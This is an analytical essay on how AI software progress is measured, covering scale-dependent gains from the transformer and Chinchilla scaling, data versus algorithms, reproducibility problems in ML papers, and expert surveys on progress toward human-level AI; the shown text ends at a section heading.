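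A more damaging criticism is that the 2024 equation assumes all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this can mislead. If laboratories with better software use less training data because they can compete without more, their models perform well despite the smaller datasets. Fitting the equation then underestimates the value of data and overestimates the effect of time, which is counted as software progress. If the laboratories with the best software also use the most data, software progress is underestimated instead. In simulations where software improved by 45% a year, moderate correlations between software quality and data use gave estimates of 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

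Whitfill also roughly estimates how far off the 2024 study could be. In the equation, β sets how quickly prediction error falls as data increases. Experiments with a fixed method give a β of about 0.37, while the study got about 0.04. Calculating the rate of software progress involves dividing by β, so the study's estimate could be about nine times too high.

The factor of nine divides the logarithmic growth rate, so a gain of 3 times a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13 times, and the total gain of 22,000 times would shrink to about 3. Software's share of the growth in effective compute would then be only 8%. Whitfill stresses that this is a first-pass argument, since the studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team attributes the low β to the size of the models in its data.

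Later studies reduce the problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a method. Whitfill did this with Snodin and Becker and still estimated software progress at 3.5 times a year. This suggests that a ninefold correction is too large, though two families are not enough to rule it out.

The 2024 estimate also leaves out post-training, which produced most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and late 2025. Later estimates include some of it, but public data on post-training compute is too sparse to measure its trend properly. According to Anson Ho's review, early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and math benchmarks. This is one reason to think the older estimate of about threefold a year is too low for recent years.

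Some of that gain requires reasoning models to use more compute each time they answer, which figures for training compute leave out. Davidson and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a second model chose the best of 100 candidate solutions to each math problem. This improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive. The method is an advance if a correct answer is worth the price, but calling it a saving in compute would be misleading for a service that answers millions of questions.

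Training for benchmarks makes software progress look faster than it is, the opposite effect from leaving out post-training. Anson Ho adjusts only slightly for benchmark training because models also improve on tasks outside the tests. The 2024 estimate is less affected because it relies on text prediction, but researchers may have adopted more favorable ways of scoring text prediction over time.

### Improvements that compute cannot measure

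Software progress includes changes that few people would call research. If a laboratory pays experts to write better training examples, its models may need less compute even though nobody has discovered a new method. The 2024 study could not separate better data from better ways of using data, so its estimates are too broad to show how much researchers learned in a year.

Other improvements have no finite compute equivalent. Suppose the old method's score on a test levels off at 70%, following

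score = 70 − 20 × √(10^24 / C)

where C is training compute. At 10^24 FLOP the score is 50%. A new method that raises it at the same compute has these gains:

| Score with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 |
| 69% | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 400 |
| 69.9% | 4 × 10^28 FLOP | 40,000 |
| 70% or more | No amount is enough | None |

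The gain grows without limit as the score approaches 70%, and beyond that C′ does not exist. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined in such cases. For example, a model without web access cannot report yesterday's news, however much compute went into its training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that teaching a model to browse produced a gain of more than 13 on one set of questions, but that number does not cover questions the old model could never have answered. An average of measurable gains can therefore leave out some of a year's most important research.

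Methods can also matter a great deal without reducing the number of arithmetic operations. FlashAttention saves time and energy but leaves the FLOP count unchanged, so estimates based on FLOPs leave it out, as does a count of new capabilities. Other methods divide training among thousands of chips or make it less likely to fail. They help laboratories use more compute, so the logarithmic split counts their benefits as gains from compute. The transformer also made large training runs more practical, and Ho's team notes that the estimated gain of 7 from the transformer may be too low for this reason. Some of the growth in compute since 2017 therefore resulted from that year's research.

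## Did the gains come from many discoveries or from a few that paid off later?

Most software progress since 2012, measured by how well language models predict text, probably came from two changes. Researchers replaced older networks with the transformer in 2017, and in 2022 they corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and data. The transformer saves more compute the more a laboratory uses, so its measured gain kept growing for years without any new discovery. Better training data may have mattered more when progress is measured by benchmarks, at least for small models. Smaller inventions helped on both measures, but far too little to explain gains of threefold or tenfold a year.

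The high estimates of software progress look odd when compared with the models themselves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the review in which Anson Ho guesses at tenfold a year, compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. The two designs are not very different, but at tenfold a year the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient.

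### What the small experiments could explain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the estimated 22,000-fold gain came from. They built a transformer of 3.6 million parameters with modern components, then swapped in older components one at a time. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a prediction loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could achieve.

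| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each block of the network | Rescaling them after it | 87% |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the network's numbers | SGD, a simpler rule | 67% |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 44% |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each block | GeLU | 17% |
| A simpler rescaling formula | The original formula | 9% |
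| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | under 5% |

Even these modest gains overstate the total when multiplied together. When the team restored four older components at once, multiplying their separate effects predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Researchers who test components one at a time can therefore credit several inventions with the same improvement.

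The full switch from an LSTM, the older kind of network, to the modern transformer improved efficiency 6.3-fold at this scale in the original paper and 7.9-fold in a November 2026 revision. The team estimated from other studies that methods it had not tested would add less than another tenfold gain. The total gain for small models was therefore less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

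### Gains that grow with compute

A scale-dependent innovation has a compute-equivalent gain that rises with training compute. On the earlier graph of capability against compute, it makes the line steeper instead of only shifting it left. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had already sorted algorithms into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones.

Gundlach's team looked for such effects by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. The training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with all the LSTM runs below 10^17. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

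The gain grew because the transformer's loss fell faster. For both networks, the team fitted the curve

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid on this text. In the revised paper, α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067). Dividing by C, the transformer's own compute, leaves a gain that grows as C^0.39. An early-style transformer had an α of 0.089, so the refinements made after 2017 barely changed the slope.

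The second scale-dependent change corrected how laboratories divided extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised laboratories with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and demonstrated the new rule with a model called Chinchilla. According to a formula that Gundlach's team derived, the correction makes almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP, but saves a factor of 1.8 at 10^21 and about 7 at 10^23. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted partly because it did little harm until training runs were huge. Finding it also took many expensive runs.

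Gundlach's team then extended the curves to the compute levels of leading models. In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, they reported a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 90% of that gain came from scale-dependent innovations. The November revision lowered the total to 3,360-fold, which is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5.

The main weakness is that the team extrapolated from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to estimate gains at up to 10^23, five orders of magnitude higher. Epoch AI calls this heroic and notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Small errors in the slopes also change the estimate greatly. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860.

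The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach's team tuned the LSTM's learning rate and chose the number of layers that worked best, but couldn't search every setting at every size. If a better training recipe made the LSTM's curve steeper, the transformer's advantage at large scale would shrink.

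Other evidence suggests that the paper understates scale dependence. The team assigned a fixed twofold gain to mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains that grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ too much to settle the size of the effect, but both cast doubt on a fixed twofold gain.

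### How a discovery from 2017 becomes progress in 2023

The two measured gains are enough to estimate how fast the transformer's advantage grew. Compute rose 30-fold between them and the gain rose from 6.3 to 26, so the exponent is

log(26 / 6.3) / log 30 ≈ 0.42

and the gain is roughly proportional to C^0.42. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the gain grows by 4^0.42, or about 1.8 times a year. The exponent of 0.39 from the revised curves gives 1.7 times, and the team's own extrapolation gives about 1.6.

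Suppose researchers publish a method ten times as efficient as the old one, its gain then grows with compute in this way, and nobody discovers anything else.

| Years after the discovery | Compute, relative to the start | Gain over the old method | New methods found since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| 4 | 256 | 103 | 0 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 329 | 0 |

Someone measuring progress against the old method would report a further 33-fold gain over the six years. This gain of 1.8 times a year would look like steady research, although all of the research was finished at the start. Comparing each year's model with the new method would show no software progress.

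The 2024 study that produced the 22,000-fold figure estimated progress at 2.7 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.6 to 1.8 times a year is 50% to 60% of that rate. Roughly half of the software progress attributed to the years after 2017 could therefore be the growing benefit of the transformer. Byrnes goes further and regards the study's rate as mostly an artifact of its method. Anson Ho, who led the study, now agrees that most estimates of software progress were misleading about its causes.

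Part of that 90% still needed further research, because it includes the Chinchilla correction, which somebody had to find. It also includes the transformer's advantage when it first appeared, which was already large. Forethought separates the effects by holding compute at 10^18 FLOP. On the original paper's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it actually did, doubling about every seven months. At the fixed level, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even at fixed compute, the transformer accounts for nearly all of the gain.

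Dividing credit by logarithms removes the effect of which input came first only if a method gives the same gain at every scale. In the table, the idea multiplies effective compute by 10 if it arrives before the first 16-fold increase in compute, but by 32 if it arrives after. Effective compute rises by a factor of 512 either way, so the idea's share is 37% in the first order and 56% in the second. The Shapley value, which averages the two shares, is 46%.

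### Comparing methods at the old level of compute

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, proposes a way to remove the effect of growing compute from the measurement. Davidson wants to know how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over the research while computing power stayed roughly constant, so a gain that appears only because training runs got bigger should not count.

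All the numbers in Davidson's example are invented. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the usual calculation gives

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

Davidson would instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP, then ask how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the corrected gain is a factor of 2.5.

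The correction is small here because compute only tripled between the two models. It is much larger in another invented example, where a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it and by a factor of 4 after compute has risen a thousandfold. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, so scale dependence would inflate their internal figures only slightly. Companies haven't published the data needed to check this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

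Repeating the comparison every year would be a good way to measure what each year's research added at the time. The transformer would get credit in 2017 for its advantage at 2017 compute. In later years, the old and new methods would both be transformers, so it would get no further credit, and the growth in its advantage would count as a gain from compute.

But the same rule undervalues discoveries whose benefits come late. A method credited with a 1.1-fold gain in its first year would keep that score even if it later cut laboratories' compute needs by three-quarters. Someone looking for the years with the most important discoveries would have to revise each method's score as training runs grew.

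More compute may also bring the discovery forward. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as experiments get larger, because even a badly built version can beat a carefully tuned older method. If nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, a crude one tried in 2026 might still have been a hundred times as efficient as an LSTM. On this argument, the researchers of 2017 deserve credit for finding it early, but someone else would probably have found it before long.

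### Was most of it better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Laboratories once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but they now use carefully processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay experts to write questions and worked solutions. Epoch AI, which considers Millidge's the best case for this view, notes that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

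Gundlach's experiments did not test better data, though some readers took the results as support for Millidge. The researchers list data selection as one of several possible explanations for the remaining gap, along with better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions. They also measured loss, which may miss much of what better data does. Training on thousands of worked math problems, for example, can greatly improve a model's exam scores without making it much better at predicting ordinary web text.

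An obvious test is to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which used one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a much larger crawl of the web. The researchers trained models on different combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

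Better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold over the six years (1.51× a year) and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold (1.24× a year), which makes data's share about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale. Upgrading both together raised it only about 15-fold (1.57× a year). As in Gundlach's experiments, multiplying the separate gains, which here gives 44-fold, overstates the combined gain.

Which data is better depends on the test. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions, computer code and medical papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English, so such material helped little. A programming test might well have reversed the result.

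The result may not hold for large models either. Small models can store little of their training data, so they benefit from careful selection, while large ones can absorb much more low-quality text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best. On the other hand, the experiment used only public data, mostly from the same web crawl. It left out the expert-written and AI-generated material central to Millidge's argument, so it could understate the role of data at the leading laboratories.

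### What people include in "algorithmic progress"

People disagree partly because the term covers many different things. Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on language models, divides them into five kinds.

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods, apart from the transformer itself | Mixture-of-experts, better optimizers | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year |
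| Methods that allow longer inputs | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimization for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Large at first, then limited by a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but of unknown size |
| Changes that are not really about efficiency | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | No meaningful figure |

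Gains from hardware optimization are limited, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its capacity, and they are easy to count twice. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, that is a real 1.5-fold improvement. But an outsider who had already assumed that all the chips were running at 60% would count the improvement twice by also treating it as software progress. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting explains part of Dario Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement a year, or about 16,000-fold over seven years.

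To check this classification, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source language model. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, which Byrnes divides as follows:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (data)

Excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold gain, and data accounts for about 45% of it on a logarithmic scale. This division shows that Byrnes's account can fit the total, but other divisions would fit too, because Byrnes chose the factors rather than measuring them.

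### Many small records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, shows what small inventions can achieve when the data and model size stay fixed. Contestants try to train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Each record comes with its design and training log, so anyone can see what changed.

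Their progress amounts to about a 1.6-fold gain in compute efficiency per year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 28-fold in total. Nearly all the time saved came from fewer arithmetic operations, and better use of the hardware added only about 10%. These figures are approximate because AI models estimated the operation counts from the contestants' logs.

The gain came from many modest records, with changes to the network's design contributing the most. It shows little sign of depending on scale, since the same improvements helped a model of 1.5 billion parameters about as much as the small one, or if anything slightly less. This fits Gundlach's finding that most refinements of the transformer save about the same share of compute at every size.

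The speedrun still suggests larger gains from small inventions than Gundlach's experiments do. For 2019 to 2023, the contest's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the experiments predict a 2.9-fold gain. Gundlach's team may have missed some useful inventions. But contestants aim at one target at one model size, and the contest's founder has said that some of their tricks probably would not work for larger models.

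### How much each explanation accounts for

The yearly gains can be compared with the 2.7-fold rate from the 2024 study, again on a logarithmic scale. The shares overlap and come from different tests, so they should not be expected to add up to 100%.

| Explanation | How researchers measured it | Gain per year | Share of a 2.7-fold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing payoff from the transformer | Loss, extrapolated from small models | 1.6–1.8 | 49–59% |
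| Better public data | Benchmarks, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.51 | 41% |
| Newer training recipes | The same benchmarks | 1.24 | 22% |
| Small inventions in the speedrun | Loss at a fixed model size | 1.6 | about 48% |

Scale dependence best explains the gains in text prediction. The revised total of 3,360 accounts for about 81% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, and most of that comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The range of 485 to 35,860 corresponds to between 62% and slightly more than 100% of the gain. The 22,000 figure is an uncertain extrapolation, so even a perfect match would only weakly support this explanation.

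For benchmarks, the case for data is stronger. Combining the transformer's growing benefit with the joint gain from data and recipes gives about 2.8 times a year, close to the older estimate. Some of that agreement must be luck, because one figure describes loss and the other describes test scores. The combined estimate is also far below Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, which includes post-training. No experiment described here measured post-training or the private data that laboratories buy, and these could explain much of the difference.

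Scale dependence is also a poor explanation for the most recent gains, because it requires compute to grow. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. GPT-5 also improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Better data and post-training can explain that improvement, and both require new work each year. Measured software progress from 2018 to 2023 therefore owes more to earlier discoveries than an equal amount of measured progress in 2025 does.

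## Can research be measured directly, by papers, effort or expert judgement?

Papers, research effort and expert opinion all give some idea of how AI research has grown over decades, but none can reliably show that one year added more knowledge than another. Papers vary widely in value, and many published advances shrank or vanished when other researchers tested them fairly. Research effort can grow much faster than the results it produces. Experts have judged progress so differently that extrapolating two surveys in the same way gave estimates of 36 years and 372 years until human-level AI.

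### Papers, patents and record scores

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared six measures of AI's output. Two are the numbers of AI papers and AI patents published each year. Three are the rating of the strongest chess program, the best score at predicting text, and the best score at classifying photographs. The sixth is an index they built from the best results on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

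The index works rather like a stock-market index. Its value on day t is

I_t = I_(t−1) × (1 + z × m / n)

where z is the average percentage by which that day's results beat the old records, m is the number of records beaten, and n is the number of tests that people added in the past year. The average gives more weight to tests with more entries. If new results beat four records by an average of 5%, and people added 200 tests during the year, the index rises by 0.05 × 4/200, or 0.1%.

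Because people keep adding tests, the index can keep growing after AI masters any one of them. Oddly, though, the same four records would have raised the index twice as much if people had added 100 tests instead of 200. The size of an improvement also depends on how a test reports its results. Raising the record from 90% to 95% accuracy counts as a 5.6% improvement, but if the test reports errors instead, the same change is a fall from 10% to 5%, which counts as 50%.

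The numbers of papers and patents doubled about every ten years. The measures based on records, including chess, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents grew about that fast after 2012. Depending on the measure, AI's output therefore doubled in a decade or grew 10 to 16 times. Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and few breakthroughs, don't stand out in their results, but the data points before 2000 are ten years apart, so a six-year slump could fall between two of them.

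To explain the growth, they use a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A covers everything else that affects productivity. The exponents come from US national statistics on companies that do scientific research and development. Employees receive about 80% of the value that these companies add, and in a competitive market that share equals the exponent for labor.

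According to the formula, doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 74%, while doubling computing power would raise it by only 15%. But computing power has doubled about every two years, or five times a decade, and 2^(5 × 0.2) = 2. Computing power alone would therefore double output every decade, which is about the rate at which the number of papers has grown. If the number of researchers also doubled every 20 years, output would double about every seven years. In the last decade of the data, papers and patents mostly fell below the model's predictions.

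The model fits the long-run trends fairly well, but neither input measures AI research specifically. L counts computer scientists and systems analysts in every field. K covers all computing, on the assumption that AI research always uses the same share of it. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt this assumption for recent years. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

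### Why papers are a poor unit

Like Project Hindsight's list of events, a paper count gives every item the same weight. *Attention Is All You Need* adds one to the total for 2017, and so does a paper whose method nobody used again. Some papers rediscover old results, as when a well-known 2015 method for shrinking neural networks reintroduced an idea from 1989. Paper counts also leave out research that companies keep secret, such as the details of how OpenAI trained o1.

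AI-written papers make the count even harder to interpret. If AI halves the work of writing a paper, researchers can publish twice as many without discovering anything more. AI can also make discoveries, so a rise in papers could mean more knowledge, more text or both. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula could not separate the two, because L includes only people. Papers written by AI would appear as a rise in A, as if human researchers had become more productive.

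### Advances that shrank under fair comparison

A count limited to papers that report an improvement over earlier methods would still include many whose improvement depends on a weak comparison. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural network methods for recommending products or other items to users, all presented at leading conferences from 2015 to 2018. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort.

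Once properly tuned, simple methods such as recommending what similar users had liked often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On one dataset, a neural method put the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time, while recommending the most popular items to everyone did so 54% of the time. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simpler methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

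Weak comparisons can spread from one paper to the next. Once researchers accept a poor method as the standard, any new method that beats it appears to advance the field, even if a simple older method would have done better than both.

In research on pruning, which makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its parameters, the main problem was a lack of comparisons between methods. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers. About a quarter compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and even the most common combination of dataset and network appeared in only 22 papers. Reported figures for the number of operations one standard network performed ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion. Pruning works, but the reviewers could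 not determine how much the field had progressed in three decades.

### Faster ways to train language models

An optimizer is a rule for adjusting a network's numbers during training, and AdamW has long been the usual one for language models. Many papers claimed that newer optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW did. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them with AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately.

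None of the optimizers tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. The best group, which includes an optimizer called Muon, was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast for the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast for the largest. Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with badly tuned versions of AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the size of each adjustment to the model made AdamW up to twice as fast.

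These gains shrank as models got larger, while the transformer's gains increased. Researchers usually test new methods on small models because that is cheaper, so their results can exaggerate the benefit to a laboratory training a large one.

Later results were more favorable to the new optimizers, and anyone who had dismissed Muon in 2025 would have had to reconsider a year later. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, added a rule that fixes the overall size of each block of weights, so that training changes only its direction. With this rule, Muon kept its advantage at 1.2 billion parameters, where AdamW would have needed 20% to 30% more text to match it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon also reached a lower loss than AdamW on models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters.

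The size of the advance also depends on whether people want to save data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) describes tests on two small language models and two image models. Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison where both optimizers used the same amount of data. When they had the same training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW won on language because Muon's own calculations took more than half the training time. Better code can greatly reduce the time these calculations take, and Wen and Hall's team cites work that kept the extra time per step below 10%.

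### Better ways to train models to reason

Research on reasoning has had similar problems, along with very small tests. Many papers report scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest math problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. If a model had a 30% chance of solving each problem, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 8.4 percentage points

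A method could therefore seem to produce a large gain by luck alone. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested recent methods with the same software and hardware, and averaged ten runs on each AIME test. The models below all started from the same small DeepSeek model and were trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2025 score |
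|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but the retest found no significant improvement. Of the methods tested on this starting model, only DeepScaleR produced robust gains across benchmarks. FastCuRL did better on the 2024 problems, but much of its advantage disappeared on the newer ones.

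Other advances held up in the same retest. Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not already learned to reason, and raised one model's score from 64% to 79% on a set of 500 math problems. Training on worked solutions from larger models also brought large gains. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from, and improved about as much on AIME 2025.

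Published results are sometimes wrong because of software bugs. The usual way to teach a model to reason is to train it on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning. Several papers reported that mixing the two stages worked better. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces these gains to errors that made the usual method look worse than it was, mainly a bug in a popular training program that silently discarded some of the data. With the errors corrected, the usual method beat all five mixed methods on problems like those in the training data. The experiments covered only mathematics and two fairly small models.

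Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested 19 alternatives to DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. In 100 training runs, none was significantly better than DPO. The significance test was strict, and with five runs per method it could have missed real gains. One alternative scored four points higher than DPO on average, but the difference was not significant. Another, SimPO, scored 11.5 points lower than DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but highest of the methods tested on a model with 7 billion.

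People tend to retest claims they already doubt, so we cannot use these studies to estimate how overstated results are across AI research as a whole. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several widely cited gains shrank or disappeared under matched conditions, but still concluded that reinforcement learning works. Counting claimed advances nevertheless favors recent years, because nobody has had time to retest most of the claims from those years. Histories that trace products back to the research behind them favor earlier years instead.

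### Does more effort mean more knowledge?

Measuring effort avoids the need to judge each paper, but the results of effort can change a great deal over time. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied this in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They define

research productivity = growth rate of results / number of effective researchers

and estimate the number of effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Spending on equipment therefore counts as effort too.

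One of their examples is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s maintaining that pace took about 18 times as much research effort. By their definition, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. Someone who measured progress by effort would have concluded that chip research was advancing 18 times as fast, when the growth rate had hardly changed.

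As with METR's time horizon, the conclusion depends on counting doublings. The number of transistors added per researcher rose enormously.

More effort may not produce more knowledge, because researchers make the easier discoveries first or because they duplicate one another's work. If five laboratories each spend a year finding the same training method and keep it secret, together they have spent five years of work on one discovery.

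Calculating AI research productivity requires a good estimate of how fast results are growing. Two estimates of software progress, 2.7-fold and tenfold a year, correspond to logarithmic growth rates of 0.99 and 2.30. For the same number of researchers, the second estimate implies productivity 2.3 times as high as the first. An error of that size could hide the effect of doubling the number of researchers.

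### Asking experts how far their field has come

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson began asking experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had moved toward human-level ability in the past twenty years (*AI Progress Estimate*). He asked them to judge each subfield as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that they could not redefine it around whatever had since gone well. Typical answers were 5% to 10%. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists all the answers up to 2017, which range from under 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to 20% for language processing. Two experts said AI had already passed human level twenty years earlier in constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as scheduling.

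If a subfield covered a fraction f of the distance in T years and continued at the same average rate, it would need another

T / f − T

years to finish. For 5% in twenty years, that is 20 / 0.05 − 20 = 380 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this method to Hanson's answers and to the group's own 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, counting the remaining years from 2020.

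| Respondents | Answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The samples explain part of the gap. Hanson asked people at conferences and private events, and their answers often agreed with Hanson's own estimate of 5% to 10%. The answers also covered subfields the 2016 survey did not, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. The 2016 survey went only to machine-learning researchers, whose methods had recently been doing very well.

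Experience explains much of the rest. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and similarly experienced people in the 2016 survey gave answers that imply 142 years. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight people.

Experienced researchers could give longer estimates because progress has accelerated. Suppose a field covered 1% of the distance to human level in one decade and 4% in the next. A researcher who worked through both decades would report 5% in twenty years, which implies another 380 years. One who arrived for the second decade would report about 4% in ten years, which implies about 240. If progress continued to quadruple each decade, the field would cover 16% and then 64%, and reach human level in a little over twenty years.

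In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine who answered a similar question reported acceleration. This question works better for comparing periods than the one about distance, because respondents don't have to decide what human level means. But they had entered their fields at different times, so their answers don't show in which year progress sped up.

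In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) suggested another explanation. People may be too optimistic when they predict a date directly, as they often are about their own projects, and more realistic when asked about past progress. The 2016 survey is evidence against this as the main explanation, because the median answer to a direct question about the date of human-level AI was also equivalent to 36 years from 2020, although other wordings gave less consistent results.

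Grace also said the answers might be meaningless, because the distance to human level may be impossible to estimate. Respondents had no common definition of human level. A robotics researcher thinking of a robot that can pick up most household objects would give a very different percentage from one thinking of a robot as skilled as a surgeon.

### Checking the 5% for analogical reasoning

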